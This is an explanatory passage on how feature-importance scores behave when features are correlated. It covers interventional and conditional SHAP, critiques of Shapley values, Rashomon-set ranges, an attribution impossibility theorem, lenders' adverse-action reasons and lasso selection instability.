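Permutation importance measures how much a model's error rises when a feature's values are shuffled. Shapley values divide a single prediction, such as an applicant's credit score, among the features, so they can be computed without knowing whether the prediction was right. Correlated features cause problems for Shapley values too, because the calculation needs predictions based on only some of the model's inputs, and analysts fill in the missing inputs in two ways. If the model in the running example is f = X1, one way attributes the whole prediction to X1, while the other can attribute 45% of it to X2, even though the model doesn't use X2.

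### Sharing out a prediction

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each is due the amount by which the winnings rise when they join. This amount depends on who joined earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. When the method explains a prediction, the features are the members, and v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With M features, the value of feature j is

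φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that only this formula has:

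- The values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- If a model is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two.

A similar theorem was the main argument for SHAP. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature. They wanted the sum to match the prediction exactly, absent features to get zero, and the values to be consistent, meaning that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set of other features as before, its value must not fall. Their theorem was that only Shapley values meet all three conditions. LIME, whose weights are a matter of judgement,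 can break the first or the third. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) shows that the theorem is false as stated and how to correct it.

Despite the theorem, Shapley values aren't the answer to every question about a prediction. For the earlier review "not good", the Shapley values are −0.5 for "not" and +0.1 for "good", the same as the weights from LIME's misleading first fit. The value for "good" is positive because it averages the word's effect in this review, where it lowers the chance of a positive rating, with its effect when "not" is absent, where it raises that chance by more.

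### Filling in the unknown features

Few models accept a row with missing values, so v(S) has to be an average prediction over possible values of the unknown features. Interventional SHAP, which some papers call marginal, draws these values from the data, ignoring the known features. Conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known features. The two differ in the same way as free and conditional shuffling.

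Take the running example again, with f = X1, a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed features, and explain the prediction for a row where both features equal 1. The average prediction is 0 and the prediction for this row is 1, so there is 1 to share out. Only one entry in the table of expected predictions depends on the version:

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
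| None | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If only X2 is known, the interventional version averages X1 over all rows and gets 0. The conditional version averages X1 over rows where X2 = 1 and gets 0.9. With two features there are two orders, each with weight ½:

| Order | X1 adds, interventional | X2 adds, interventional | X1 adds, conditional | X2 adds, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
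| X1, then X2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| X2, then X1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Both versions satisfy all four properties, including the rule that a feature that adds nothing to v gets zero. Under the conditional version, X2 adds to v because knowing X2 helps to guess X1. The properties govern only how to divide v, so Shapley's theorem can't determine which version to use.

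The difference remains after averaging over many rows. For any row, the conditional values are x1 − 0.45·x2 for X1 and 0.45·x2 for X2. Analysts rank features globally by averaging the absolute values over the data, which here gives about 0.50 for X1 and 0.36 for X2. The interventional averages are 0.80 for X1 and 0 for X2.

For the equal mix ½X1 + ½X2, interventional and conditional Shapley values both give each feature 0.5 at the same row. An applicant with interventional values could easily tell a lender who uses f = X1 from one who uses the equal mix. With conditional values, she would have to notice the difference between 0.55 and 0.5.

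### Which version is right?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but offered independent draws as an approximation, because the averages are hard to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that SHAP should have been defined with the independent draws. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional averages, citing the work of Aas and colleagues as an example.

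Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's features from the numbers typed into the program. A person's waist circumference and body mass index are closely related, and either may affect the other, but typing a different waist measurement into the program doesn't change the entry for body mass index. To find what each input does to the output, the analyst should therefore set some inputs by hand and let the others vary as they normally do. This gives the interventional average, which can be computed without knowing what causes what outside the computer. They support this with an example much like the one above, in which f = X1 and X2 is an exact copy of X1. The conditional version splits the credit evenly between the two features even though f doesn't use X2, so a nonzero conditional value doesn't show that the formula uses a feature.

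Aas and colleagues, at the Norwegian Computing Center, argue that if v(S) is meant to be the best guess of the prediction from the known features, it should use all the information in those features. For f = X1, someone who knows that X2 = 1 would guess 0.9, and a guess of 0 would ignore that information. They warn that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations even for a linear model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the objection as being to the use of rows that never occur, which can lead to implausibly large values for highly correlated features.

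The formula f = 5·X1 − 4·X2 illustrates both sides' reasoning. When both features equal 1, the prediction is again 1. The interventional values are 5 and −4. They describe the formula accurately, since raising X1 alone by 1 raises the prediction by 5, but they look absurd to someone who knows that the two features nearly always rise and fall together. The conditional values, 0.95 and 0.05, look more sensible. But a developer who saw only those values would not know that the model subtracts four times X2, and would be surprised by its output on the first row where the features disagree.

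Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, reject both versions as general measures of importance and call the choice between them a catch-22. Interventional values depend on extrapolation, so they can reflect predictions for impossible rows, and a developer can build a model whose scores look misleadingly harmless. Conditional values depend on which columns the analyst counts as features. Suppose the table contains a second copy of X2, and f = X1 uses neither copy. At the same row, the conditional value of X1 falls from 0.55 to 0.40 and each copy of X2 gets 0.30, so the unused columns now get most of the credit even though the formula and its predictions haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different figures for a sensitive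 feature, depending on whether they included a column that duplicates it.

Kumar and colleagues describe a fix proposed by Frye, Feige and Rowat, which uses causal knowledge to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If X1 causes X2, only the first order in the table above counts, and X1 gets 1. If X2 causes X1, only the second counts, and X1 gets 0.1 while X2 gets 0.9. These are reasonable answers to a causal question, but both causal directions produce the same data, so the direction has to come from another source.

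Kumar and colleagues object to Shapley values even when features are independent and the two versions agree. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero. For a row with values 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. The even split is defensible, because knowing either feature alone leaves the expected prediction at zero, but it doesn't show that raising the second feature by 1 would add 10 to the prediction, while raising the first by 1 would add only 0.1.

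### Choosing a version for a purpose

The interventional version is the better choice for finding out which features a lender's formula uses. If the formula ignores a feature, that feature gets exactly zero, however strongly it is correlated with the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also calls this version the natural one for debugging. A nonzero value for a correlated feature deserves more caution, because its size may depend on combinations of feature values that never occur.

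Conditional values suit someone who wants to know which features carry the information behind a prediction. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, in which a lender avoids certain neighbourhoods and thereby excludes a racial group. If a model used only postcodes but the data also included race, race would get a nonzero conditional value, which an auditor would want to know. Race would also get a nonzero value if the lender used a legitimate feature correlated with race, so the value is a reason to investigate, not proof that the model uses a proxy for race.

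X2's Shapley value of 0.45 is the average of the 0.9 it contributes when nothing else is known and the 0 it contributes once X1 is known. Even when choosing what to measure, a biologist would learn more from those two numbers than from their average.

Reporting one total for a group of correlated features avoids part of the dispute. In the running example, the pair's total is 1 under either version. Aas and colleagues propose grouping dependent features this way, and *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that group scores can succeed on some simple functions where single-feature scores cannot. As with permutation importance, the total doesn't show which feature in the group the model uses.

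Conditional values are also harder to compute. With M features, either version involves 2ᴹ sets of features, more than a billion when M is 30, so software usually samples the sets or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. The conditional version also requires estimating how the unknown features vary given each set of known ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes these estimates with tabular foundation models, large neural networks pretrained on many tables that can make predictions on a new table without further training.

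That paper describes the conditional version as standard, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used implementation for tree-based models, use the interventional version by default. A chart labelled "SHAP values" is therefore ambiguous unless its author names the version.

### A value does not show what a change would do

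A positive Shapley value does not necessarily mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction, though people often read it that way. Kumar and colleagues give a counterexample with a single feature, so correlation plays no part. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0 and the prediction at x = 1 is 2, so the Shapley value of x there is 2. But 2 is the model's highest possible prediction, and any change in x would lower it.

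With one feature, the value is always the prediction minus the average prediction. It doesn't depend on whether the curve is rising or falling at that point. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this observation into a general theorem. They make three main assumptions:

- The values add up to the prediction minus the average. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's value depends only on its own function.
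- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
- Some of the data used for the average lie outside the neighbourhood in question.

Suppose an analyst uses a feature's Shapley value to decide whether the prediction rises or falls as that feature increases near the case. The theorem shows that, in the worst case over all models in the class, her chance of recognising a rising model and her chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1, whatever rule she follows. She could do as well by tossing a coin. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes the slope of a linear piece elsewhere, which shifts the average prediction and can make the Shapley value equal any number. A rising model and a falling model can therefore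 have the same Shapley value.

The theorem covers interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP violates the first assumption because it gives X2 credit when f = X1, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect that a different proof would yield a similar result. The theorem also does not apply if the analyst knows that the model is linear. She can then recover a feature's coefficient by dividing its SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean.

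To see how SHAP does on models people actually train, rather than in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues tested it on small neural networks for five tabular datasets and convolutional networks for three image datasets. They used scores from SHAP and other methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. On some tabular tasks, simpler local methods did much better, including LIME and the gradient (the slope of the model's output at the case being explained). On images, all the methods were near chance.

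The first of these tests treated a higher SHAP value as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. But if f = X1 and X1 has mean zero, a row with X1 = −1 has an interventional value of −1, even though raising X1 raises the prediction. Under the test's rule, SHAP would do no better than chance on many linear models, although a reader who accounted for the feature's mean would get every direction right. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a common misreading of SHAP, but weaker evidence that the values contain no information about direction.

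Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, an analyst can enter several higher incomes and compare the predictions. The researchers calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to check whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the inputs, this would catch over 90% of such sensitivities with no false alarms. Direct queries can also produce unrealistic rows, but the analyst can at least see which rows she is testing.

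### Credit for features that cannot matter

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. The definition uses minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction. When the features in such a set are fixed, no change to the others can alter the prediction, and every feature in the set is needed for this guarantee. A feature is irrelevant to the prediction if it belongs to no such set.

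Their example has three independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If x1 = 1, the model outputs x2. Otherwise it outputs x3. For the row (1, 0, 1), x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 guarantee the output of 0. The third feature is irrelevant because the output doesn't depend on x3 when x1 = 1, but its Shapley value is 1/8. For the row (1, 1, 1), the first feature has a Shapley value of 0 even though it is relevant, since x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 guarantee the output of 1.

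The Shapley value of x3 is 1/8 because the calculation starts with no feature values known. Before x1 is known, learning that x3 = 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 3/4. So x3 gets credit of 1/4 in each of the three orders where it comes before x1, even though it turns out not to matter for this row. It gets none in the other three, so the average is 1/8. Correlation cannot be the cause, because the features are independent and the interventional and conditional versions agree. The value is correct as an account of how the expected output moves from the average to the prediction, but a refused applicant would be mistaken to take it to mean that x3 played a part in her refusal.

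*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) presents a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant one has the largest Shapley value in absolute size. Such examples prove that Shapley values can rank features wrongly, but not how often this happens in models trained on real tabular data. The logical definition of relevance also has a limitation, because it counts a feature as relevant even if the feature could change the prediction only at a combination of inputs that never occurs.

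Huang and Marques-Silva checked the SHAP software against exact Shapley values for 3,200 predictions on six datasets of yes-or-no features. The software ranked all the features in the right order for only 3.5% of the predictions. Some of the errors may have been swaps between features with nearly equal values, but a user can't tell from the software's output which positions in a ranking are reliable.

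Later, similar work keeps Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the failures to the choice of v, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts a replacement for v inspired by classic game theory. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models with numerical outputs.

One way to respect the logical definition is to set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. For the row (1, 0, 1), the first two features then get ½ each and the third gets zero. Irrelevant features always score zero under this definition, but the scores no longer show the direction or size of a feature's effect on the prediction. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* also finds that its proposed replacements for v are at least as hard to compute as the original.

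## Why equally accurate models rank features differently

An importance score can describe one model perfectly and still be wrong about another that predicts just as well. A biologist who uses a model to learn about genes therefore has no reason to trust one accurate model's ranking over another's. A lender that retrains its model every year may give refused applicants different reasons from one year to the next, even if borrowers have not changed.

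### How far the scores can move

In the running example, f = X1 is the best model, and the equal mix is almost as good. Both have the form (1 − t)X1 + tX2, where t is the weight on X2. The expected squared error of such a model is 1 + 0.2t², since X1 − X2 has variance 0.2. Permutation importance works out as 2(1 − t)(1 − 0.9t) for X1 and 1.8t² for X2:

| t | Error above the best | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
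|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5% | 4.35 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.53 | 5.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.71 | 10% | 0.21 | 0.90 |

At a tolerance of 5%, t can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. X1 always ranks first, but its highest score is about eight times its lowest. X1 scores highest in the model 1.5X1 − 0.5X2, which overweights X1 and uses X2 to cancel the excess, so shuffling X1 greatly increases the error. Once the tolerance passes 5.5%, some models rank X2 first. At 10%, there is a model in which X2 scores four times as high as X1, although the outcome depends on X2 only through X1.

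Differences in error this small are easy to miss. With 100 test rows, the equal mix would look at least as accurate as f = X1 in about one sample out of seven. The expected difference between them reaches two standard errors at about 330 rows.

In this example, conditional permutation importance gives X2 a score of zero in every linear model and X1 a score of 0.38 times its weight, so X1 stays ahead of X2 wherever X1's weight is positive.

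### Reporting a range

Model class reliance is the lowest and highest importance that a feature has in any model in the Rashomon set. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* introduced it so that analysts could describe a prediction problem rather than a single model. For linear models in the running example, the range at 5% tolerance is 0.55 to 4.35 for X1 and 0 to 0.45 for X2, counting negative scores as zero. These ranges do not overlap, so every linear model within that tolerance relies more on X1 than on X2. At 10% tolerance, the ranges widen to 0.21 to 5.59 and 0 to 0.90. They now overlap, so they no longer show that every model relies more on X1.

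The method finds the lower end by minimising a weighted sum of a model's ordinary error and its error after shuffling, adjusting the weight to get the tightest bound for models within the tolerance. For the upper end, it rewards a large error after shuffling instead of penalising it. Both searches are fast for linear models with squared error. The upper end is much harder to find for many other classes, and the paper leaves the problem open for neural networks.

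The researchers tested the method on COMPAS, using 3,373 black and white defendants from the Broward County data. They studied flexible models that predict the COMPAS violence score from age, race, sex, number of priors and whether the charge was a felony. They expressed importance as a ratio, where 1 means that shuffling has no effect on error and 2 means that it doubles the error. At a tolerance of about 10%, the ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.56 for race and sex together, and from 1.77 to 3.61 for the other three features together. Shuffling race and sex therefore raises the error of any good model in the class by at most 56%.

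This bound is more informative than the score from a single model, which was 1.09 for race and sex. Applying it to COMPAS requires the further assumption that some good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured stand-ins for them. Nobody can check this without its formula. The gap between the two ranges is also uncertain, because the 95% intervals that allow for sampling error overlap, running up to 1.73 for race and sex and down to 1.62 for the others.

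A range of importance scores also depends on the chosen class of models. In simulations that fitted linear models to a curved relationship, the range's intervals still covered the true model's reliance at moderate curvature, where ordinary bootstrap intervals were starting to fail, but they were two to four times as wide. At stronger curvature, both kinds of interval failed. More data generally made coverage worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong answer.

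Separate ranges for each feature don't show how the scores vary together. *Variable Importance Clouds* keeps this information by representing each good model as a point whose coordinates are its importance scores for all the features. In the running example, X2 can score 0.45 in a model where X1 scores 0.55 or in one where X1 scores 4.35. A point in the cloud can prove that a single model reverses the ranking, which overlapping ranges alone can't do.

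### When the set of good models changes too

Rudin and colleagues point out that replacing even one row of the data can also change an importance score. It can change the range of scores over the Rashomon set as well. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from 124 rows of an artificial dataset, each made by picking 124 rows at random with replacement. Across these samples, the number of good decision trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. One feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, so some good trees did not rely on it. In another sample, the range was 0.33 to 0.36, so every good tree seemed to rely on it.

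Their remedy combines all these sets into a single distribution for each feature:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the rows.
2. Find every model in the class whose loss on that sample is within the tolerance of the best.
3. Compute the feature's importance in each of these models, and record the share of models in which it is at most k, for every value of k.
4. Repeat for many samples and average the shares.

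The result is the Rashomon importance distribution. An analyst can use it to find, for example, the median importance or the chance that the feature helps a randomly chosen good model at all. Step 3 works with any importance score that has a limited range, including permutation importance and SHAP.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems. It separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones perfectly, but so did four simpler methods. A harder task was to predict, from one training set, how important each feature would be to the true formula on 500 new datasets. The method's intervals contained the right value 95% of the time, while each competing method almost always missed it for at least one feature. On the noisy problems, the method's intervals from 50 independent datasets had a typical overlap of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, against less than 0.55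 for model class reliance and the clouds.

The researchers then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV RNA in 14,614 infected cells. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, ranked first, with a 78.4% chance of positive importance. The range from model class reliance included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, so that method alone would not have shown whether the gene matters. Donnelly and colleagues describe their result as evidence that good models need the gene. The 78.4% figure doesn't support this, because the other 21.6% of the distribution belongs to good trees that gain nothing from the gene. The result is a reasonable basis for choosing which gene to study next.

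The guarantee that the distribution approaches the truth assumes that models close to the true process in loss are also close to it in importance. Importance can converge slowly as loss does. In the running example, X1's score can fall from 2 to 0.55 when the error rises by 5%. The distribution also weights every good model in a sample equally, so a feature with many possible thresholds may get more weight than a yes-or-no feature because it appears in more of the trees, without carrying more information. Computing the distribution also requires listing or sampling all the good models, which in 2023 was possible only for sparse trees, linear models and close relatives of linear models.

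### An impossibility theorem

Three independent researchers have argued that no ranking can escape this kind of disagreement. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties that people might want:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
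- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

Their theorem is that no ranking can have all three properties if, for any two features in a correlated group, some model in the class scores the first higher and another scores the second higher.

No feature ranking can be complete, stable and faithful when two equally accurate models order the features differently. Suppose one model scores salary above bonus and the other scores bonus above salary. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say salary. If the ranking is stable, it also puts salary first for the second model, so it is not faithful to that model. The same argument works with bonus first.

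Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Their Lean project contains 305 theorems, most of which AI agents wrote in a single session, and the central one assumes only the premise. The check also exposed two contradictions in the assumptions behind their other results. Lean cannot verify whether the premise is true of a lender's data.

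Caraker and colleagues compare their theorem with Kenneth Arrow's result on voting, and concede that a single fixed ranking obviously can't agree with models that rank features differently. The theorem's value therefore lies almost entirely in showing when good models disagree. They prove that this happens when two features play interchangeable roles in the data, because swapping the two columns in a model that favours the first feature produces an equally accurate model that favours the second.

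Correlation alone does not make features interchangeable. In the running example the correlation is 0.9, yet at 5% tolerance every good linear model gives X1 the higher permutation score. The ranking "X1, then X2" is therefore faithful, stable and complete for that set of models. Equally accurate models can also rank features differently when the features are independent. If the outcome is the sum of two independent features plus noise, 1.1X1 + 0.9X2 and 0.9X1 + 1.1X2 are equally accurate and rank the features in opposite orders, although the scores differ only slightly. Good models can differ much more in how they use strongly correlated features.

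Caraker and colleagues also explain why the problem affects boosted trees, which are added one at a time to correct the errors of the trees before them. If an early tree splits on salary, it removes much of the error that bonus could have corrected, so later trees gain less by splitting on bonus. With another random seed, the trees may split on bonus first. A simplified version of this argument predicts that at a correlation of 0.9, the feature used first will have about 5.3 times as many splits as the other. In their simulations, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. Lean verified that the formula follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions describe real trees poorly.

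### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to see how common the problem is. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value on up to 500 fixed rows. The seed determines which random 80% of the rows and columns are used to train each tree. Without this sampling, the 20 models would be identical.

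A dataset counted as unstable if it had at least one pair of features with a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, whose order differed from the majority order in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). By this definition, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable.

Datasets with many features meet the definition easily. A dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, and it counts as unstable if a single correlated pair flips, even if both features are nearly useless. In the survey, 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features were unstable, compared with 93% of those with 20 or more. The survey didn't measure how often the most important feature changed, although Caraker and colleagues introduce it as if that happened in 68% of datasets.

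They also call 68% a lower bound, because 20 models would detect a pair with a true flip rate of 10% only 32% of the time. (Elsewhere they put the chance at about 60%, which their own calculation gives for a true rate of 15%.) But the true share could also be lower than 68%. By the same calculation, a pair that truly flips 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, and a table with many features can contain many such pairs.

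In a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal average importance scores, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different scores switched order only 2% of the time. Some of the flips came from changing the test rows along with the seed. When Caraker and colleagues kept the test rows fixed, the number of unstable feature pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

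Changing the importance score does not remove the problem. In another comparison on the same dataset, 41% of pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance. In a dataset of 32,581 Lending Club loans, by contrast, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Correlation is therefore a reason to retrain a few models and check whether their rankings disagree.

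### Averaging the scores

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models with different seeds, averaging each feature's scores, and reporting a tie where the averages are too close to separate. They call this method DASH. The number of models it needs depends on the pair. If Δ is the difference between two features' long-run average scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model, keeping the flip rate of the averages below 5% takes about

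2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. When Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For worst perimeter and worst area, Δ is only about 0.15σ, so the formula gives 120. Averages of 25 models still flipped 30% of the time for this pair. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so there was just one average to look at.

Two features are tied under the significance test if their average scores differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. The standard error shrinks as the number of models grows, so two features may tie only because too few models were trained. The perimeter and area features, whose averages differ by 0.15σ, would probably tie with 25 models and separate with 200. Only features with exactly equal long-run averages would stay tied however many models were trained.

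Averaging importance scores over models trained with different random seeds usually produces a ranking that another analyst can reproduce by repeating the procedure. For someone studying the data, this is better than relying on one arbitrary model. But the average covers only the models that one training procedure tends to produce. It leaves out other accurate models, and adding seeds will not reveal those the procedure never finds.

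It is also easy for an explanation method to be stable but wrong. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reliability index of 1/(1 + d), where d is the average change in an explanation after small disturbances, such as retraining the model. A method that gave every feature the same score in every model would get a perfect 1. The paper therefore offers the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness.

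An importance score averaged over retrained models can be unfaithful to the model in use. Suppose a table contains two identical income columns from different credit bureaus, and retraining produces models that use only the first column about half the time and only the second the rest of the time. The columns' average scores are tied, which fairly summarizes the training procedure, but the lender's installed model uses one column and ignores the other. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this difference, noting that one fixed model gives one reproducible ranking. For work on an installed model, they advise showing its own SHAP values with a warning alongside the average.

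### The reasons a lender must give

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, which says applicants should learn, for example, that the problem was a recent change of job. In its official interpretation of the rules, the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, requires that the principal reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

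Caraker and colleagues simulated such notices for 10,000 loan applications. Five of the eight features were kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime, with correlations of 0.7. They trained 25 models, and for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on which model supplied it. Salary and bonus swapped places most often. Averaging across the models gave every applicant a stable main reason, but this is close to automatic, because 25 models have only one average. The data were artificial, with five features designed to overlap, and models trained on real loan data may disagree much less, as the Lending Club result suggests.

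Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender could defend the averaged ranking to a regulator, but this is hard to reconcile with the CFPB's phrase "actually considered or scored", which refers to the model that refused the applicant. The other 24 models played no part in the decision. If the lender's model used salary and ignored bonus, salary is the accurate reason, even if an equally good model would have used bonus. In the example with two credit bureaus, suppose the first bureau has recorded the applicant's income wrongly and the lender's model uses only that bureau's column. She needs to know which record to correct, and she can't learn this from an average that ranks the two columns equally.

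For the notice, the lender should compute scores from the installed model, using interventional SHAP so that features the formula doesn't use get zero. The lender can still retrain the model a few times as an internal check. If the main reason keeps switching between salary and bonus, the combined score for all kinds of income, also taken from the installed model, may be a steadier reason to report. Combining them would also leave room on the notice for reasons unrelated to income. However, an applicant who reads only "income" cannot tell which entry to check.

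A lender that wants stable and faithful reasons for its decisions could base those decisions on the average output of all 25 models. An averaged model's Shapley values are the average of the individual models' values, so averaging the signed values for each applicant would describe exactly the model that made the decision. The reasons would probably also change less at the next retraining, but the lender would be running a black box 25 times as large.

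## Whether sparse models avoid the problem

A lender that used a sparse model would not need importance scores to find its reasons, because the formula shows which features it uses. But correlated features are a problem for sparse models too. When two features carry nearly the same information, the training algorithm tends to keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps can depend on chance. The formula still reliably shows how the lender makes decisions, but it can be as misleading about borrowers as any importance score.

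### Choosing between duplicates

Take the table with two identical income columns from different credit bureaus, and suppose that the best total weight on income is 0.8. Because the columns are identical, only the total affects the predictions. These four formulas therefore have the same error:

| Weight on first column | Weight on second column | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
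|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 1.3 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 1.94 |

The lasso penalty is λ times the sum of absolute weights, so it is the same for the first three formulas and for every other split in which neither weight is negative. Which formula is chosen then depends on the software. A program that starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them one at a time gives the whole 0.8 to whichever column comes first in the table. A penalty on the number of features rules out formulas that use both columns, but the two single-column formulas still tie, so proving that a model is optimal doesn't show that it is the only optimal one.

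When two features are near-duplicates, which one the lasso keeps depends on the sample. In the running example, where Y = X1 + ε, the lasso keeps X1 and drops X2 if it has enough data. But if the correlation between the features is 0.99 instead of 0.9 and the sample has only 100 rows, X2 is more strongly correlated with the outcome than X1 is in about a quarter of samples. In those samples, a lasso with a penalty strong enough to keep only one feature keeps X2.

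More rows would solve that problem, but they don't always help. Suppose the outcome is X1 + X2 plus noise, where X1 and X2 are independent with variance 1. A third feature, X3, also has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, but adds no information about the outcome once both are known. The covariance of X3 with the outcome is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, compared with 1 for each of the other two. So if the analyst starts with a very large penalty λ and gradually lowers it, X3 enters the formula first. For λ between 1.4 and 2.4, the lasso uses X3 alone, even with unlimited data. At lower values of λ, X1 and X2 also enter, but X3 keeps some weight.

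### Ten parts of one housing survey

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, show how unstable the lasso's choice of variables can be on real data. They used the lasso to predict the logarithm of a home's value from 150 variables in the American Housing Survey, plus 12 indicators for missing answers. They chose the penalty on a random tenth of the 51,808 homes, then split all the homes at random into ten separate parts and fitted a lasso to each with that penalty, so that any differences between the fits would come from the data alone.

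Each lasso left out more than half of the variables. Which ones it left out varied from one part of the data to another, with few stable patterns, but the accuracy hardly changed. Mullainathan and Spiess explain that correlated variables, such as the number of rooms and the floor area, can substitute for each other in predicting the price. In their main analysis, the lasso didn't use the number of dining rooms, but they warn against concluding that dining rooms are unimportant to a home's value.

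Correlation between variables is probably not the only reason the lasso's selections change between samples. A variable whose effect is close to the lasso's cut-off would be selected in some samples and not others even if it were independent of all the other variables. Mullainathan and Spiess also typically add overlapping columns on purpose, because these can help a penalised model predict, so selections might be more stable in data without them.

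Caraker and colleagues make the stronger claim that the lasso gives one feature in a correlated group infinitely more importance than the others at any correlation above zero. This fairly describes near-duplicates, but not correlated features in general. If the outcome is the sum of two features with a correlation of 0.5, plus noise, a lasso with λ = 0.3 and plenty of data gives each feature a weight of 0.9.

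### Elastic net and stability selection

The elastic net adds a penalty on squared weights to the lasso penalty:

λ Σ [α|βⱼ| + (1 − α)βⱼ²]

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix. Cunningham (2026), in *Regularization in Practice*, sums up its behaviour as "selection + grouping". The last column of the table shows why the squared term groups duplicates, since it is smallest when they share the weight equally. The tie is gone, and the formula no longer depends on the order of the columns.

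However, the elastic net also gives weight to features that add nothing. In the running example, a lasso with λ = 0.3 gives X1 a weight of 0.85 and X2 a weight of 0. An elastic net with the same λ and α = ½ gives them weights of 0.63 and 0.23. The elastic net's weights vary less from sample to sample, but its formula is longer, and more than a quarter of its total weight is on X2, which is useless once X1 is known.

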